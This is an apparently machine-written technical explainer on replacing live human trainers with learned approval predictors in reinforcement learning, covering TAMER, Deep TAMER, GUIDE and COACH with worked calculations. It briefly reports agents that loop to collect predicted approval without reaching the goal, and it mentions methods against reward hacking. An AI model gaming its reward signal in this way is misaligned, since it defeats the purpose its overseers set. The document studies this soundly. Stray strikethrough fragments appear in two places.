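# Replacing Live Human Trainers with Learned Approval Predictors, from Deep TAMER to Language-Model Judges

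## What a human trainer supplies and three ways a model can replace it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects a high numerical score. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns the score, but for many tasks nobody can write that rule well. One alternative is to have a person, the trainer, watch the agent on a screen and rate its actions as it takes them. Trainers can be good judges, but they press a key only now and then, respond a moment late, and stop after about fifteen minutes. Researchers therefore fit a model, called an approval predictor, to the ratings and use it to supply the judgments that the trainer doesn't. An early version of this method played Tetris in 2008. Current versions include language models that grade the work of other language models.

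### Rating a game of Tetris

Suppose a person is watching an agent play Tetris. The *state* is what the agent has in front of it: the blocks already on the board and the piece now falling. An *action* is a choice of where that piece lands. A *policy* is the agent's rule for getting from states to actions, and learning means changing the policy. The *reward* is the number that arrives after each action, for instance the number of lines it cleared. The *return* is what an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to make large, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

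return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the agent has two options. It can clear one line now but bury a gap under the new piece, then clear no more lines for a while. Or it can clear nothing now, keep the board tidy, and clear four lines two turns later. The first option has a return of 1. The second has a return of 4γ², where γ is the discount factor, which comes to 3.24 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.5. Below 0.5 the agent chooses the first option, and at γ = 0 the four later lines add nothing to the return.

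When the person's keypresses replace the line count, a competent player who sees the buried gap presses the key for disapproval (−1) after the quick option and the key for approval (+1) after the patient one. An agent that sets γ to 0 and chooses the higher immediate rating then makes the patient move without looking ahead, because the rating already reflects the player's foresight. Much of what follows depends on how far such ratings can substitute for the agent's own foresight.

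### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008) built an agent on this idea in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They assume that the trainer has a function H(s, a), the rating the trainer would give action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s, a), and in state s takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

Fitting Ĥ is supervised learning, the ordinary business of predicting labels from examples, with actions as the examples and ratings as the labels. In the Tetris version the program describes the board by 22 numbers, among them the column heights and the count of buried holes, and describes an action by how much it changes each of them. The predicted rating is a weighted sum of those changes. While one piece falls, the trainer can rate the placement of the previous one. If they do, the program takes the difference between the actual rating h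 and the predicted one and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have shrunk the error:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · (h − predicted rating) · Δfᵢ

Here Δfᵢ is the change in the i-th board number and α is a small step size. If the model predicted 0.2 for a placement that buried one hole and the trainer gave it −1, the error is −1.2 and the weight on holes drops. From then on, the model predicts a lower score for every placement that buries a hole, in any column and on boards the trainer has never seen. The reason to fit a model is that one keypress can cover many situations in this way.

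The program changes nothing when the trainer gives no rating. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that silence is ambiguous, since the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. They also note that Ĥ doesn't have to match the size of the trainer's ratings, only rank the available actions in the same order as H, because the agent uses only the ranking. They suspect that H changes over time because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the model has to keep learning and give recent ratings more weight.

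The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly classifies TAMER as "reward replacement", since TAMER replaces the game's own score with predictions of a person's ratings. This section is about how far a model can also replace the person who gives those ratings.

### Why the discount is zero

Knox and Stone set γ to 0 because, as in the Tetris example, they assume that the trainer already considers each action's long-term consequences when rating it. An agent that added up future ratings would count those consequences twice.

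The choice also simplifies credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. When a game gives a reward only at the end, the agent has to consider hundreds of actions. An attentive trainer responds within seconds, so only the last few actions are candidates. It can still be unclear which of them the trainer was judging, and this matters a good deal in fast games.

A discount factor of zero is still an extreme setting. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed earlier systems that learned from human ratings and found discount factors between 0.7 and 0.99, whereas programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. Even the system that used 0.99 discounted heavily, because it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second away counted for about 13% of its value. Researchers had all moved toward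 heavy discounting, apparently without remarking on it.

Knox and Stone found experimental support for the drift in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They added up the ratings from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 of them gave more positive reward than negative. This can become a problem when a task ends at a goal and γ is 1. If the agent can repeat a loop of actions whose ratings add up to slightly more than zero, it can collect reward forever, whereas reaching the goal stops the ratings. To test this, they took predictors fitted to 19 trainers of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out. They then had a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximize the predicted ratings at various values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 predictors led to the worst possible performance, in which the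 car never got out. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. In all 19 cases, the failing agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted approval per episode than the agent at γ = 0.

I̶t̶ There is a caveat.

Those trainers had rated an agent running at γ = 0, and they might have rated a more far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in a small grid world, where people trained an agent that was already using the discount factor being tested. From both experiments, they conclude that tasks that end at a goal need heavy discounting of human ratings. For tasks with no fixed end, their 2014 article reports the first success with a far-sighted learner, so the case for γ = 0 is strong for tasks that end at a goal but weaker for others.

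Setting the discount factor to zero also has drawbacks. The predictor learns which actions the trainer approves of, but not the goal they serve. If someone blocks the usual route to the goal, a TAMER agent needs new ratings, whereas an agent that had learned the goal could plan a detour. A TAMER agent also accounts for long-term consequences only as far as its trainer's ratings do. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a much later method meant to prevent certain kinds of reward hacking, also pairs a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted judge.

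### The 2009 experiments

Knox and Stone tested TAMER in 2009 on two games chosen to differ in speed. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which placed less than one piece per second, and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, which acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions. For each game, at least a quarter of the trainers couldn't program. Every trainer had one key for approval and one for disapproval, and nobody told them how the agent learned. They knew the game's official score and were instructed to train for it. The agents never received that score, but the experimenters could use it to measure their performance.

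In Tetris, the agents averaged 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The closest comparable learner in the literature needed 120 games to reach 50. The best methods eventually scored far higher. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, though it learned nothing from the first 500. Most trainers quit by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

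The Mountain Car experiment compared TAMER agents with two copies of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from the game's own reward. One copy had settings tuned for performance after 3 episodes, the other after 20. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes each, with the first agent as practice. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode copy throughout. They beat the 20-episode copy for the first five episodes, then did about as well. Agents from the five best trainers consistently beat both copies, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode copy.

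These samples are small, and the Tetris comparison sets new data beside other people's published figures. The trainers were probably also keener than average, since the instructions Knox and Stone posted online offer a choice of vodka or dinner to whoever trains the best Tetris player. Still, it is believable that a person's ratings get an agent to decent play very quickly, and that progress then stops roughly when the person has no more useful feedback to give.

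### Three degrees of replacement

Models can take over different amounts of the trainer's job, and using the term "learned reward" for all of them understates how much the differences matter.

The first way is for the predictor to fill the gaps between ratings while the person keeps watching. TAMER works this way during training. So does Deep TAMER (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which replaces the weighted sum with a deep neural network so that the agent can learn from raw screen images. Nine people each trained an agent on the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes, giving a rating about once every 25 time steps, while the network chose the action at every step. The trainer was there the whole time, and Warnell and colleagues state that they want the agent to learn "throughout the interaction with the human and not after". If the network overrates a bad habit, the trainer can see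 it on the screen and punish it.

In the second degree, the predictor keeps training the agent after the person leaves, as a surrogate trainer. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 participants rate agents by hovering a mouse over a scale, while a second network learned to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the participants stopped, and the network supplied ratings for another ten minutes of training. These ratings still reflect one person's standard as it was when they left, but the agent keeps changing and can start behaving in ways that person never rated. Ji and Chen (2025) observe in *Pref-GUIDE* that earlier real-time methods typically assume the trainer stays, so this is a break with TAMER.

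The third way is to use a judge that was never fitted to this trainer. There may not even be a trainer. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a language model that learns to simulate human behaviour. A task-specific judge or simulator evaluates each output and returns a numerical reward, often with a written critique on points such as believability or respect for social norms. A reward model fitted to strangers' comparisons is another example. Whoever wrote the criteria or labelled the data set the standard, perhaps long before and with other tasks in mind.

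| Degree | Who sets the standard | What the designers fit | How often the program queries the model | Does human correction continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filling gaps (TAMER, Deep TAMER) | The trainer, live | A predictor of this trainer's ratings, with updates all through the session | At every step, to choose the action | Yes, at any moment |
| 2. Surrogate trainer (GUIDE) | The trainer, through ratings from before they left | A predictor of this trainer's ratings, frozen once they leave | At every further training step, to supply the rating | No, unless someone calls the trainer back |
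| 3. Outside judge | Whoever wrote the judge's criteria or labelled its data | Nothing to this trainer; at most a model of other people's judgments | Typically once per finished output | Not from a live trainer, though designers can revise the criteria |

Some cases are hard to classify. When the Tetris trainers quit after five games, their agents stopped learning and played on with a fixed policy. This resembles the second degree, except that an error in the predictor could make the agents clear fewer lines but could not change their policy. A variant from Ji and Chen combines many evaluators' predictors by vote and trains each agent on the consensus. Each predictor began with a real person watching a real agent, but the consensus is not any one person's standard, and a trainer who disagreed with the majority would have an agent that learned from the majority's view.

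## Turning sparse, delayed ratings into a predictor: Deep TAMER

In Bowling, Deep TAMER's trainers pressed a key only about once every 25 actions. Their ratings also came late, and because the agent took about 20 actions a second, it was unclear which of the last few dozen actions a rating referred to. Warnell and colleagues handled the sparse, late ratings and the raw screen images with fairly standard components, and most of their algorithm is simple enough to check with a calculator.

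### Which action was the rating for?

Training adjusts the network's estimate Ĥ(s, a) to shrink a penalty, the *loss*, which Warnell and colleagues define for every pairing of an action with a rating h:

loss = w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

The squared bracket grows as the estimate moves away from the rating. The weight w is the probability that the trainer meant the rating for this action at all. Suppose the action occupied the interval from time tˢ to time tᵉ, and the trainer pressed the key at time tᶠ. If they were reacting to this action, their delay was somewhere between tᶠ − tᵉ and tᶠ − tˢ seconds, so the weight is the probability of a delay in that range:

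w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = tᶠ − tᵉ to t = tᶠ − tˢ

Here f is a probability distribution over human delays, which the designers have to assume. Actions that came after the rating or long before it get a weight of zero.

Before Deep TAMER, Knox and Stone shared out credit this way in Mountain Car, because the actions came too fast to rate one by one. They assumed that each keypress refers to exactly one action and gave each candidate action credit equal to the probability that it was the one. They admitted that the assumption would sometimes be wrong, but expected little harm because neighbouring actions share the credit anyway. They ruled out delays under 0.2 seconds, since people don't react that fast. With a uniform distribution of delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, about three actions shared each rating.

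Warnell and colleagues also chose a uniform distribution but stretched it from 0.2 to 4 seconds. The interval is 3.8 seconds long, so f equals 1/3.8 all the way through it, and at 20 actions a second each action lasts 0.05 seconds. That gives:

actions per rating = 3.8 / 0.05 = 76

weight of each action = 0.05 / 3.8 ≈ 0.013

Suppose the trainer presses the key for disapproval 10 seconds into a game. Each of the 76 actions between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds then gets the label −1 with a weight of 0.013, and the weights add up to 1. Perhaps the trainer disliked that the agent released the ball from a bad position at 7 seconds. The release gets the label −1, but so do the 75 other actions, many of them pointless button presses while the ball was rolling.

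So most of the labels are attached to actions the trainer wasn't judging. The method can still work because these errors partly average out. Ratings arrive about every 1.25 seconds and each covers 3.8 seconds of play, so a typical action receives about three of them, and similar actions receive more over the session. The estimate that minimizes a weighted squared error is the weighted average of the labels. If a group of similar actions has received +1, +1 and −1 at equal weights, the best estimate for them is 1/3. Pressing "up" while the pins are already falling has no effect, so over many throws it should receive much the same mix of ratings as pressing "down" at that moment, and the two estimates should end up close. Releasing the ball from a good position should receive mostly approval. With enough rated throws, the estimates differ where the choice of action matters.

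The averaging can also go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a Deep TAMER agent in the 3D game Minecraft, at four actions a second and with rating delays uniform between 0.2 and 2 seconds, so each rating covered about seven actions. The agent could walk forward, turn left or turn right, and when required to patrol the edge of a room, it sometimes got stuck turning left and right repeatedly. The paper attributes this to the overlapping intervals of successive ratings. If the agent turns left and then right, disapproval of one turn also counts against the other, and approval of the correction also counts in favor of the mistake.

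### One rating, many predictions

The original TAMER used the same kind of weights in a different loss. It added up the weighted predictions for all the actions in the interval and compared the total with the rating once:

TAMER's loss = ½ · [h − Σ wⱼ Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ)]²

If two actions each have a weight of ½ and the rating is +1, TAMER's loss is zero when the model predicts 1 for both actions, but also when it predicts 2 for one and 0 for the other. Deep TAMER's loss is zero only when the model predicts 1 for both. Warnell and colleagues hypothesize that their loss is closer to what trainers intend, because people rate individual actions, but they did not compare the two losses in isolation.

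There is a decent mathematical argument on their side. If the trainer was judging exactly one action, and action j was the one with probability wⱼ, then the expected squared error of the prediction is Σ wⱼ[Ĥⱼ − h]², which is Deep TAMER's loss summed over the interval. But because the weights add up to 1, the same sum also splits in two:

Σ wⱼ[Ĥⱼ − h]² = [Σ wⱼĤⱼ − h]² + Σ wⱼ[Ĥⱼ − H̄]²

where H̄ is the weighted average of the predictions in the interval. The squared bracket just after the equals sign is TAMER's loss, apart from the factor of ½. What Deep TAMER adds is a penalty on predictions that differ from one another within the same four seconds. That keeps the model from pinning all the credit on one arbitrary action, which is useful when data are scarce. It also pulls the estimates for a good action and a bad one together whenever they happen close in time, and in the Minecraft loop they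 did.

### From 51,200 numbers to 100

The state in Bowling is the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers. If the network had to learn to recognize a bowling lane from scratch, the trainer would lose patience long before it learned to predict their ratings.

Warnell and colleagues therefore taught the network to process images before the trainer began rating. They used an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the 51,200 numbers into 100, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the original screens from those 100. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, so it needs screens but no ratings. The screens came from an agent pressing random buttons in a simulator. Afterwards they dropped the decoder and froze the encoder's 76,035 adjustable numbers for the rest of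 the experiment.

The part that learns from the trainer is a small network on top of the encoder. It takes the encoder's 100 numbers, passes them through two layers of 16 units, and has one output for each of the four actions: do nothing, up, down and bowl. This gives it 1,616 + 272 + 68 = 1,956 adjustable numbers. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 ratings, which is little data for fitting 2,000 numbers and far too little for 78,000. When a rating refers to an "up", the program sends the error back through only the "up" output, then through the layers that all four actions share.

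A frozen encoder may miss details that matter to the trainer, because it learned what helps to redraw the screen. A bowling ball covers few pixels, so losing it would add little to the redrawing error, but the trainer's rating depends on where the ball goes. Random play can also miss screens that only a competent player reaches. Neither problem stopped the agents in Bowling, where the screen looks much the same from the first throw to the last. A game whose later levels look nothing like its opening would be a harder test.

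### What the replay buffer does

The program keeps every rating, together with the actions it might refer to, in a store called the *feedback replay buffer*. At each step it does the following:

1. It encodes the two latest screens.
2. It computes Ĥ for all four actions and takes the one with the highest value.
3. It records the state, the action and their start and end times.
4. If the trainer has pressed a key, it finds every recorded action with a weight above zero, adds these to the buffer with the rating, and updates the network on them immediately.
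5. On every tenth step, it draws several old ratings from the buffer, with all their actions, and updates the network again.

The immediate update is there so that the trainer can see that their keypress did something. The updates from the buffer do most of the fitting. In 100 steps there are typically 4 updates from new ratings and 10 from the buffer. A 15-minute session at 20 steps a second has 18,000 steps, which works out at 720 ratings and 1,800 buffer updates. (At the figure of 1,000 ratings that Warnell and colleagues give as typical, trainers were a little quicker than one in 25 steps.)

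The 720 ratings, at 76 actions each, produce about 55,000 labelled examples, but the trainer pressed a key only 720 times. If the game ran at 40 steps a second, each rating would label 152 actions and the total would double to about 110,000, with no extra feedback from the trainer. Replaying examples from the buffer doesn't add human judgment either. It helps because each update changes the network only a little, so a single pass over the ratings would leave much of their information unused. If the trainer misjudges a throw, the program copies the mistake onto 76 actions and trains on it again each time it is drawn from the buffer. Replay also can't supply the trainer's opinion of behaviour they never saw. The network still estimates a rating for that behaviour by extrapolating from examples that seem similar.

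The buffer also works against giving recent ratings more weight, which Knox and Stone had wanted because trainers' standards may rise. A rating that enters the buffer early stays available for the whole session, and at first it has few others to compete with. There are 2.5 buffer updates for every new rating. If the program draws old ratings uniformly, then by the end of a session with N ratings it will have drawn the j-th one about

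2.5 · ln(N / j)

times for each rating that a batch contains. With N = 720, that's about 11 times for the tenth rating and fewer than 2 for the 360th. So the opinions the trainer held in the first minute, about an agent that could barely play, get the most practice. Warnell and colleagues did not consider limiting the buffer's size. In a quarter of an hour this may not matter much, and the immediate updates partly offset it, but in a longer session it could.

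Knox and Stone found that an agent could usually learn by always choosing the action with the highest predicted rating, without the occasional random actions that most learning algorithms use to find better options. If the agent repeats a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing that action until its predicted rating drops below that of another, which the agent then tries. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about. Finding the highest-rated action is also harder with a continuous control, such as a steering wheel, than with four buttons, so Zhang and colleagues later gave Deep TAMER a second network to propose continuous actions.

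### Nine trainers and a bowling game

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down to choose a starting position, releases the ball, and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling without the extra balls after the last frame, so the maximum is 270. Deep reinforcement-learning systems of the time scored between 35 and 70 after days of training.

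*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) explains why Bowling, such a simple game, gave those systems trouble. A player who knocks down all the pins in one turn gets the points for it only at the end of the next turn, mixed in with that turn's own score. An algorithm that relies only on the score tends to credit the wrong throw, whereas a person can see the pins fall and easily judge the throw. Bowling is therefore close to an ideal case for human feedback.

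Each of the nine Deep TAMER trainers first played two games so that the experimenters could measure their skill. They then practised giving feedback for ten minutes, during which they could ask questions. The experimenters then reset the agent and recorded a new 15-minute session. For comparison, nine people followed the same procedure to train agents with the original TAMER, which used a linear model with separate weights for each action. Warnell and colleagues also ran two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, which learned from the game's own score.

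On average, the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched them. The agents also beat the best previous method for Bowling, which learned from human demonstrations. Linear TAMER, Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. That is a very short time for Double DQN and A3C, but their published runs of 50 to 100 million steps, a fairer comparison, also failed. Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER's average score at around 180 and its best at around 200, compared with about 150 for the professional and 70.5 for Double DQN.

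These results are old, and the algorithms that Deep TAMER beat date from 2015 to 2017. Xiao and colleagues later trained an agent that scored slightly higher in Bowling (187) by combining human feedback with the game's score. In Minecraft, the Deep TAMER agents that Arumugam and colleagues trained learned to reach a goal, but only after many ratings, and in some trials of the patrol task they permanently forgot what they had learned.

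The most interesting 2017 result is probably that agents beat their own trainers, because it means the trainer's skill at the game doesn't limit the agent's. This is possible because recognising a strike is easier than bowling one. But the trainers had only two games to show their skill, and Bowling also suits this kind of learning because every frame starts with the same ten pins on the same lane. An agent that has found one good position and one good swerve can score well by repeating them.

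It's hard to tell which part of the algorithm accounts for its results. Linear TAMER lacked the deep network and the replay buffer, and it used the older loss. Warnell and colleagues think the linear model was the main problem, which is plausible with pixels as input. But they did not run Deep TAMER without the autoencoder or without the buffer, so this experiment can't show how much either one contributed. They chose the other settings by intuition, because every additional comparison would have needed more people. They also tested only one game. Arumugam and colleagues fairly complain that the results don't include the number of ratings needed to achieve them.

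Two omissions matter more for replacing a trainer. The study reports game scores but not how well the network predicted ratings it hadn't been trained on. A high score shows that Ĥ ranked the right action highest often enough to bowl well, but not that it had learned the trainer's opinions. The trainer was also present throughout, so the scores don't show whether an agent would keep learning well from the network alone.

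### Choosing a delay

Warnell and colleagues ran one comparison between settings, testing a uniform distribution of delays with nine trainers and a Gamma distribution, which Knox and Stone had given as an example, with eight. The agents with the uniform distribution did better, even though it is cruder. The Gamma distribution, with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, looks like a realistic picture of reaction times. It rises quickly to a peak at about 0.28 seconds and then tails off, with an average of 0.56 seconds.

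The reason is that the trainers tended to wait until they could see how many pins had fallen, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the release or swerve that mattered. The uniform distribution puts 2/3.8, or about 53%, of its weight on delays in that range. The Gamma distribution puts about 0.6% there, or about 1.2% if its curve starts at 0.2 seconds instead of zero. With the Gamma distribution, nearly all the credit therefore went to whatever buttons the agent was pressing as the pins came down, when its actions could no longer affect the result.

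This study is small, with eight or nine trainers on each side, and it shows only that a wide distribution beat one aimed at the wrong moment. A Gamma distribution with its peak at 3 seconds might have beaten both. Warnell and colleagues give the lower bound of the winning uniform distribution as 0.2 seconds when describing the method, but 0.28 when describing this comparison. The discrepancy makes little difference, because with 0.28 each rating covers about 74 actions instead of 76. It may be a slip, since 0.28 is also the second parameter of the Gamma distribution.

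Researchers haven't settled on a standard delay since. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, describes the best choice of distribution as unclear and largely unexplored. COACH, a rival method, assumes a fixed delay, which its inventors set at 0.2 seconds and Arumugam and colleagues at just over a second. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used the Gamma distribution for an agent that learned from spoken feedback. Zhang and colleagues also noticed the inconsistency and tried to avoid the problem by having trainers rate continuously, which let them assume one constant delay for everybody.

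In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested how much a wrong guess about feedback delay harms learning, using a simulated trainer whose delays they could set. In an 8-by-8 maze, the simulated trainer gave positive feedback for every move that brought the agent closer to the exit and negative feedback for the rest. The feedback came immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. When the agent ignored the delay and added the feedback to the game's reward, it lost the advantage that feedback had given it over an ordinary learner. With the researchers' own method, which combines a Deep TAMER predictor with a second network trained on the game's reward, the agent still learned well even though the method wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

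A simulated trainer in a small maze is an easy case, and the second network could make up for some of the predictor's mistakes. Still, the maze results are consistent with the Bowling results. The wrong distribution in the maze still covered all the delays that occurred, while the Gamma distribution in Bowling gave almost no weight to the delays that occurred there. Spreading the credit too widely seems to do fairly little harm, though it requires more ratings to average over, and leaving out the action that the trainer meant seems to do much more.

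Because the trainers waited for the ball to reach the pins, they rated the result of each throw. A discount factor of zero relies on the trainer to look ahead, but in Bowling they didn't need to, because the ball reaches the pins within a few seconds and the four-second window applied their rating to the throw. If the result took a minute to appear, the trainer would have to judge the move before knowing the result, or else rate it too late for the window to include it.

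## Deciding what the predicted rating means

Deep TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted rating, which works if the rating measures how good the action is in the long run. But a trainer who presses the approval key may only mean that the agent did better than it usually does. In that case the predictor can fit every rating perfectly and still lead the agent to the wrong action.

### Reward, value and advantage

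A designer can read a rating in three ways.

If the predicted rating is a *reward*, it measures only the immediate benefit of the action. The agent should then look for the behaviour that maximises the sum of ratings over time, with later ratings discounted by γ. Zhang and colleagues chose this interpretation for GUIDE.

If the predicted rating is an *action value*, written Q(s, a), it already accounts for all of the action's consequences, so the agent should choose actions using the rating alone, as TAMER and Deep TAMER do.

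If it is an *advantage*, it compares the action with the agent's usual behaviour. Let V(s) be the average value of the agent's actions in state s, weighted by how often its policy picks each one. Then:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The agent should take an action with a positive advantage more often. But it shouldn't store the advantage as a fixed property of the action, because the advantage depends on V, which changes whenever the policy does.

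### How a perfect fit can rank the wrong action first

Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, with values 1, 2 and 3. Early in training, the policy picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, so the state's value is V = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 1.1. When the agent tries B, a trainer who rates advantages gives it 2 − 1.1 = +0.9. Later, after the agent has discovered C, the policy picks A 10% of the time and C 90%, so V = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 3 = 2.8, and the trainer gives C only 3 − 2.8 = +0.2.

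A predictor fitted to both ratings learns 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C, so an agent that follows it goes back to B. The trainer made no mistake, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. It's easier to see what went wrong from the ratings this trainer would give to all three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (V = 1.1) | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Late (V = 2.8) | −1.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

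Each row has the actions in the right order, since subtracting the same number from all three can't change their ranking. The error comes from comparing B's early rating with C's late one. The trainer would now give B −0.8, but the late policy never picks B, so the trainer never gives that rating.

### Do people rate this way?

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The experimenters told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good". A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took an unnecessarily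 long way around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

The dog ignored the ratings and followed a script. It behaved badly, alright or well for the first two rounds, and every dog took the alright route in the third. The first step of the third round was therefore the same action in the same place for everyone, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's first two rounds | Mean rating of the step | Median |
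|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after a bad history differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. So people who had seen worse behavior mildly praised the same step that the others scolded. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, which could just be fatigue, but fatigue can't easily explain why the ratings here differed in sign.

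This is good evidence that ratings depend on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that they are advantages. When a dog always takes the long way round, its first step has an advantage of 0 because that is what the dog usually does, yet people rated that step −18.3. If ratings were advantages, the good dog's lapse should have drawn the harshest ratings, but it didn't. People may well compare an action both with the agent's habits and with the behaviour they ultimately want. The participants had also been told how well trained their dog was, whereas an ordinary trainer has to work that out by watching.

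There are practical reasons to rate an action relative to the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do this. Trainers praise a good action less as it becomes a habit, which saves effort. They also reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for ratings of this kind, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Actor-critic algorithms normally learn two things: a policy, called the actor, and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each action went than expected. COACH drops the learned critic and uses the trainer's rating f instead. It has no approval predictor at all. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(s, a) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the update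 after a rating is:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more probable, and α is again the step size. A positive rating moves θ in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for common actions receiving more updates because the agent takes them more often. An action with a probability of 90% gets nine times as many updates as one with a probability of 10%, so each of its updates is given a ninth of the weight.

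In the example with three actions, both ratings now have the right effect. The +0.9 makes B more frequent while A is the main alternative, and the +0.2 later makes C more frequent. The program uses each rating once and then discards it, so it never compares the two numbers.

If the ratings equal, on average, Q(s, a) minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the action, the updates improve the policy until no small change can improve it further. Both advantages and action values meet this condition. To give exact advantages, though, a trainer would have to know the policy's action probabilities, which in practice they can only estimate from what the agent does.

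For live training, COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of past update directions, each multiplied by a factor λ at every step so that it fades. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ratings of +1 and −1, they set λ to 0.95, which halves an action's credit about every 0.45 seconds. A third button gave +4 with λ at 0.9999, which halves the credit in just under four minutes. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, one press of that button could reinforce nearly everything the robot had done.

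One of the researchers taught the COACH robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple ones but not the two that the researcher taught in stages, such as driving back and forth between the objects. It tended to forget the first part while learning the second.

A separate demonstration shows one way this can happen. The researchers used many rapid rewards to teach the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The rapid rewards had given staying a high predicted rating, so the single reward was lower than predicted and reduced the estimate for staying below the one for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive rating makes the rated action more likely. The robot study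 used a single expert trainer and has no statistics, but the mechanism is clear enough that the failure doesn't look like chance.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms with simulated trainers in an 8-by-5 grid, running each combination 99 times. When the simulated trainer gave exact advantages, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts. When the trainer instead rated every action by a fixed standard, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. However, the TAMER update they print adds a fifth of each rating to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's version moves the estimate toward the rating. If they ran the printed rule, the comparison, including the 29% figure, was not a fair test of TAMER. The robot's unlearning couldn't occur under that rule, because a positive rating would always raise the total.

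### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to raw screen images by adding a deep policy network and, as in Deep TAMER, a frozen encoder and a replay buffer. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, stores windows of up to ten actions in its buffer, each window ending with an action the trainer rated. With the decay factor λ set to 0.35, the last action gets full credit, the one before it 35% and the one before that 12%. Training also rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities close to even, so a few keypresses are enough to change which action is most likely, and the trainer can see their effect.

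Replaying old ratings is a problem if they are read as advantages, because each rating reflects the policy the agent had at the time. Arumugam and colleagues multiply each replayed action's update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for how often the agent takes the action but not for the change in the trainer's standard. Suppose the probability of action B has fallen from 10% to 1% by the time the program replays its old rating of +0.9. The ratio shrinks the update to a tenth, but the update still pushes the policy toward B, whose advantage is now roughly −0.8.

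Two of the authors did all the training. In the easier task, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room. Over five runs, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach it within a few episodes, though Deep TAMER needed more ratings. COACH with a simple linear policy failed. In the patrol task, with three runs each, Deep COACH circled the room at a steady pace, while Deep TAMER stopped often. Deep COACH also sometimes forgot what it had learned, but it usually recovered within a few updates. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes per task.

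The trainers gave fewer ratings as the Deep COACH agent improved, and hardly any at the end, as we would expect if feedback depends on the agent's current policy. But the trainers had themselves designed the algorithm around that assumption, so it would be surprising if they had trained differently.

I̶t̶ The comparison also doesn't isolate the advantage reading.

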